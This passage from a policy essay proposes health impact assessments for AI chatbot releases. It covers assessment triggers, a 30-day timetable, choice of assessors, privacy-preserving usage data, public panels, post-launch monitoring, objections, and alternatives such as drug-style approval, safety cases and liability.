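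The health trigger should include any release that substantially changes how a chatbot answers medical questions. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and which can draw on a user's own health data, would clearly qualify. But *Emerging shadow health systems* reports that by then more than 230 million people a week were already asking the ordinary ChatGPT about health, so a company could greatly change the health advice people get without launching anything called a health product.

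HIA teams also check whether anyone can still change the proposal. In *Health Impact Assessment (HIA) of a Fluvial Environment Recovery Project*, a study of a riverside scheme in a Spanish town, this was the first screening criterion. Dropping an assessment that comes too late makes sense for a public project with a fixed budget. But a company shouldn't be able to avoid assessment by finalising its product early, so it should have to notify the assessors when it starts developing a feature that meets a trigger.

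### What could be done in 30 days?

A health supplement could use the same 30-day period as the US executive order, although nothing in the order provides for one, and many products that matter for health would fall outside it. A possible timetable is:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | The developer describes the change, the alternatives and the expected users. The assessors choose pathways from the standing list and publish, or deposit for later publication, their reasons for leaving others out. |
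| 4–14 | The developer's staff run standard tests on the old and new versions, including long conversations with simulated users. The assessors check the results and study usage data. |
| 8–16 | The standing panel discusses the change. Forecasters estimate how many people will use it heavily and how many will switch from rivals. |
| 17–21 | The assessors rate each effect and calculate scenarios where they can. |
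| 22–24 | They send the developer their recommendations. |
| 25–30 | The developer changes the release or writes its reasons for refusing. A committee of its board reviews the answer. |

HIA teams have worked this fast before. The Scottish team that assessed the first COVID-19 lockdown finished in a week. *Anticipated health effects and proposed countermeasures following the immediate introduction of telework* describes a rapid HIA of Japan's sudden move to working from home in spring 2020. Five specialists in occupational medicine formed the steering group and limited the assessment to the first few months. But neither team needed a company to hand over confidential data, and both assessed changes that people could easily imagine.

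A month is too short for a trial with people, which is the most useful kind of evidence. The trial by Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks for the conversations alone, before any analysis. A developer would have to start such a trial earlier, with a nearly finished version, or treat the first stage of the release as the trial. If the assessors have evidence from neither, the supplement should state that nobody has measured the effect on people, so that readers don't accept a reassuring test with simulated users as a substitute.

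### Recommendations that need an answer

Suppose a company wants to open a companion mode with permanent memory to 16- and 17-year-olds. A useful recommendation would ask the company to keep memory off by default, offer the mode to a randomly chosen tenth of eligible users for three months, and expand it only if those users' symptoms of depression stay within an agreed limit. "Consider the needs of younger users" would be too vague, because the company could accept it without changing anything.

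The developer would have to adopt each recommendation before launch or publish its reasons for refusing. EU law on strategic environmental assessment similarly requires a public authority that adopts a plan to publish a statement of how it took the assessment into account and why it chose the plan over the alternatives. The authority can still choose a harmful plan. The developer could withhold trade secrets from its published reasons, but not the fact that a recommendation was made.

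Under a voluntary scheme, a contract would have to create this duty. The contract should let the assessors publish on the launch date without the company's approval. Otherwise the company could commission an assessment and withhold it if it disliked the findings.

### Who should carry it out?

| Assessor | Expertise | Access to data | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Excellent on the product, usually thin on public health | Complete | Severe, because the company wants to launch |
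| An outside firm that the developer pays | Can hire whatever specialists it needs | Whatever the contract allows | Serious, because it wants more work from the developer |
| A public health agency | Strong on population health, usually weak on AI | None without a law or an agreement | No commercial interest, but possible political pressure |
| An independent panel | Can combine both fields if it has permanent staff | None without a law or an agreement | Depends on who appoints and pays it |

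None of these would do well alone. The developer has to run many of the tests because only its staff can work with an unreleased model at short notice. But they shouldn't choose the scope or judge the results. A firm working for the developer is only slightly more independent, as the European chemical industry's use of consultants showed.

In the most promising arrangement, a public health agency would lead the full assessment and set the triggers and standard tests. An independent panel would apply them to each release, using data and test results from the developer. Companies would pay into a common fund in proportion to their number of users, but the agency would choose the panel. Bockting and colleagues suggest that technology companies might want to pay into an independent research fund because independent studies would increase public trust in chatbots. A company expecting bad results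 seems unlikely to volunteer, so the payments would probably have to be compulsory.

There is a similar debate about the federal cyber tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the executive order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. It recommends bringing in research centres that work for the government and don't depend on developers' money. It accepts that this would take more time and resources, but notes that the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. No health body has an equivalent team ready to assess chatbots. One could come from proposals such as the Office of Rep. Balint's *Addictive Design Act Section by Section*, a summary of a US House bill that would create a task force of federal agencies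 to evaluate addictive chatbot features.

### Usage data and privacy

The assessors would need to know how many people use the product, their approximate ages, and what they use it for. They would need the distribution of use as well as the average, because an average of ten minutes a day could mean everyone uses a chatbot for ten minutes, or one person in 20 uses it for more than three hours. Other useful data include late-night use, how often safety systems detect a crisis, and how all of these changed after earlier updates.

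Companies currently control this information. Parikh and colleagues contrast this with drugs and pollution, where governments require reports that give researchers independent access. They call for compulsory data-sharing, independent audits and registries of AI exposure. They also warn that company data cover only active users, so relying on these data would be as misleading as studying smoking only in people who buy cigarettes. The full assessment would therefore need surveys that include non-users. Congress.wiki's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) summarises a US Senate bill from March 2026 that would direct federal health agencies to add questions about chatbot use to national surveys. Adding these questions would be a cheap way to start linking AI use to health.

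Conversations with chatbots can be very private, so assessors shouldn't read them without a good reason. Often they could write an analysis program, let the company run it on its own computers, and receive only the totals. An auditor would have to check that the company had run the program properly and on the right data. For studies that link use to symptoms, researchers could recruit volunteers who give informed consent to share their chat histories and answer questionnaires, though these volunteers may differ from other users.

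Totals for small groups can still reveal something about individuals. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise to each published figure. Noise that typically changes a count by about ten makes no practical difference to a count of 40,000 heavy users, but it would make a count of 12 suicidal teenagers in one town almost meaningless. This protects the teenagers but also hides a cluster that a public health agency would want to investigate. A few accredited researchers would therefore need access to more exact data in a secure facility, with legal penalties for misuse.

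### Taking part when there are hundreds of millions of users

About half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, according to a 2026 Pew survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). That is too many people to consult in workshops, but assessors could survey a sample of them. A random sample of 2,000 people gives a margin of error of about two percentage points whether the product has 1 million users or 500 million. Such a sample would include very few people with psychosis, for example, so the assessors would need to recruit extra people from groups at higher risk.

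Surveys measure opinions people already have, and most people have never thought about permanent memory in a chatbot. Smaller groups with time to discuss a proposal can form a view of it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) includes a public workshop designed for decisions about access to NHS scans. The workshop would also suit a chatbot, because participants question the developer's scenarios of benefit and harm and may add others.

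*Strategies to optimise the health equity impact of digital pain self-reporting tools* provides a practical model for choosing safeguards. The study used a Canadian health equity assessment that other researchers had adapted for digital technology. Three online focus groups identified people the tools could disadvantage, the likely effects on them, and possible remedies. A fourth group then selected the most promising remedies.

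For AI, the full assessment could include several such groups, with teenagers, parents, people with mental illness and people who don't use chatbots. A standing panel of perhaps 40 people, chosen by lot and paid for their time, could advise on supplements. Its members would have to keep unreleased products secret, so they couldn't consult anyone else. The panel would also represent only its own country, although a release may reach a hundred countries on the same day.

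Panel members could judge which harms are acceptable, which safeguards people would tolerate, and what the assessors have missed, but they shouldn't vote on whether a feature causes depression. *Why (not) use AI* (2025) points out that most tools for anticipating AI's effects serve AI experts, and reports a study that gathered lay people's views of good and bad effects. Those views often conflict, so the supplement should report the panel's disagreements instead of an average view.

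### Conditions after release

An age limit is the most obvious condition, but enforcing it requires knowing how old users are. Adam's Law requires companies either to establish each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. Under a related California law, phones and app stores will pass on a user's age bracket. People who use a website instead may have to show an identity document or let software estimate their age from their face. The state's draft rules reject the usual method, in which users declare that they are old enough.

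Policy experts also disagree about whether age limits are the right approach. ITIF, a Washington think tank, prefers parental controls because families and children differ (*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, 2026). Gaia Bernstein, a law professor, replies in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), a policy paper for the Brookings Institution, that children routinely get around such controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. An HIA could help by checking what share of parents use the controls on the current version. If only 10% did, the company couldn't reasonably count the controls as a safeguard for everyone.

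Monitoring would start on the launch date. From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require companies to report how often their companion chatbots refer users to crisis services, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. That number is hard to interpret by itself, because it could rise if the chatbot upset more people, if more people joined, or if the company got better at detecting distress. Assessors should ask for the rate per 100,000 users and, after any change to the detection system, run the old and new versions side by side for a while.

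The developer should also agree before launch what would make it change or withdraw the feature. Some limits can apply to individual users. The April version of a California bill, AB 1988, would have required a companion chatbot to pause after a user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026). Such a rule is easy to check, though a pause might cut off someone who has nobody else to talk to at that moment.

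Limits for a whole population are harder to set because, as in the companionship example, an average over everyone offered a feature can hide harm to the few heavy users. Suppose a company offers its companion mode by lottery and follows 2,000 likely heavy users who were offered it and 2,000 who were not. If 40% of those offered it become heavy users, and it worsens their depression scores by 0.3 standard deviations (both figures are invented), the average effect among the 2,000 offered it would be 0.12 standard deviations. The margin of error would be about 0.06, so the company would probably detect the effect. A sensible rule would therefore stop the expansion if likely heavy users did clearly worse, regardless of the overall average.

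Withdrawing a feature can hurt people who have come to depend on it. The plan should include notice, a gradual reduction, and information about other help, unless keeping the feature available during that time would be more dangerous than withdrawing it at once.

These measures don't work for published weights, because the developer can't monitor other people's copies, impose a time limit or switch off a companion mode. Anyone can remove the safeguards, and a company unaware of the HIA can put the model in an app for children. Publishing weights also has benefits, including for health research. Kirk and colleagues could adjust their model's friendliness only because its weights were public. A reasonable compromise would be to run the model as an online service for several months, measure its effects, and then decide whether to publish the weights. That would still reveal little about altered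 copies, so the assessors should also consider the most harmful alterations that are cheap to make.

### Objections

Developers would object to the delay. A month's delay could postpone a better medical assistant as well as a harmful AI companion, and the supplement should count the loss to people who would have benefited like any other health effect. In most cases the work could run alongside security tests and marketing preparations, and minor releases wouldn't need it. Some launches would still be late, particularly when the assessors found a problem, so an HIA is useful only to a company that accepts that possibility.

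The worry about competitors is more serious. Bernstein argues that no company can make its companion safer by itself, because users who want a more engaging product will go elsewhere, so she proposes a minimum standard for every company. This is a persuasive case for a compulsory rule in a large market, but it doesn't help a company that acts voluntarily. Even a compulsory rule wouldn't stop people from using foreign services or running published models themselves, so assessors would need to estimate how many would switch. Compliance would also burden small developers more. Sharing the full assessment would help them, as would exempting products with few users, except those designed for children or sick people.

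People who worry most about catastrophic risks might fear that assessing loneliness and screen time will take attention away from biological weapons. The two kinds of work mostly need different staff, since a psychiatrist who studies companion chatbots wouldn't otherwise be testing a model's knowledge of viruses. But senior managers have limited time, and a long report on everyday health could fill a board meeting. The HIA should therefore have its own budget and never delay or replace tests for catastrophic risks. Good results for everyday health should never offset a dangerous capability.

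The hardest objection to answer is that companies would use HIAs as cover. A company could publish a long report, accept the easy recommendations, and tell journalists that public health experts had reviewed its product. Companies can also influence the rules beforehand. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes how OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a ballot measure on chatbots in 2026. They dropped it after child safety groups and others criticised its content and the decision to bypass the legislature. Adam's Law then built on the measure's framework. Companies often know which rules are workable, so their influence doesn't show that the law is weak, but it is a reason to look closely at what they want left out.

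Several rules would make it harder for companies to use an HIA to deflect criticism. The assessors would not issue a certificate, companies couldn't advertise that a product had passed, and every refusal would be public. Experts could also refuse to take part unless the company first promised to provide the necessary data and to answer the recommendations before launch. If no company accepted those terms, it would be better for outsiders to publish only the full assessment of the class, without supplements.

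### Other ways to do the job

Bernstein's preferred method is closer to drug approval. Before launching a new AI companion, a company would have to show that it stays within safety limits, doesn't encourage excessive use, and doesn't displace human relationships. Regulators would monitor it afterwards and could order a recall. US law generally treats software as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, but Bernstein wants regulators to consider its actual effect on health instead. She notes that most recalls are voluntary and argues that the power to order one makes companies careful.

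Drug approval has a great advantage over HIA because the company has to prove its case and the regulator can refuse. It would suit a companion product for children, where the use is fairly definite and a delay would do limited harm. It would work badly for a general-purpose model, because a drug has a fixed formula and a stated use, while a chatbot has countless uses and may change several times during a trial. Approval usually takes years, and even then the trials are often too small to detect rare harms. An "actual effect" test would also cover a huge number of products, since video games and delivery apps affect health too. HIA could help regulators choose the few AI features that should require this kind of approval.

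A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British offshore oil operators have had to write them since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Safety cases suit catastrophic risks better than HIA does, because the developer has to state exactly why a disaster won't happen, and critics can attack each step. They are less suitable for effects on loneliness or jobs, which are mixed, and nobody has agreed what "safe enough" means for them. Safety cases can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

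Health technology assessment is the natural choice when a hospital or health service is buying an AI tool. Hill and colleagues recommend assessing the clinicians and the AI together, justifying the choice of comparison, and sometimes approving a tool only on condition that its maker collects more evidence, with criteria for stopping. An HIA could do all of this. But Hill and colleagues think NICE would find it difficult to introduce some of their other recommendations soon, such as requiring a full specification of the system and a plan for controlling changes to it. A panel assessing a consumer chatbot would probably find it harder to get the same information, because it would have less leverage than NICE, which can withhold a recommendation that the maker wants.

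Liability applies after harm has occurred, so it needs no forecast. It can compensate victims, and it gives companies a financial reason to be careful with every product, including those an HIA would screen out. Bernstein recounts that in March 2026 a jury in the first trial over social media addiction found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user. Adam's Law will let children who suffer actual harm from a violation, or their parents on their behalf, sue chatbot companies.

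Courts are much less able to deal with a small increase in a common illness. In the companionship example, a relative risk of 1.3 would mean 130,000 depressive episodes a year among heavy users instead of 100,000. The feature would have caused the extra 30,000, about 23% of the total. A civil court normally requires a claimant to show that the product more likely than not caused the harm, and a claimant relying on statistics alone would need a relative risk above 2. All 130,000 claimants could therefore lose. Some might have better evidence in their own conversations. A published HIA could also help them by showing what the company knew before launch, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer a vague one.
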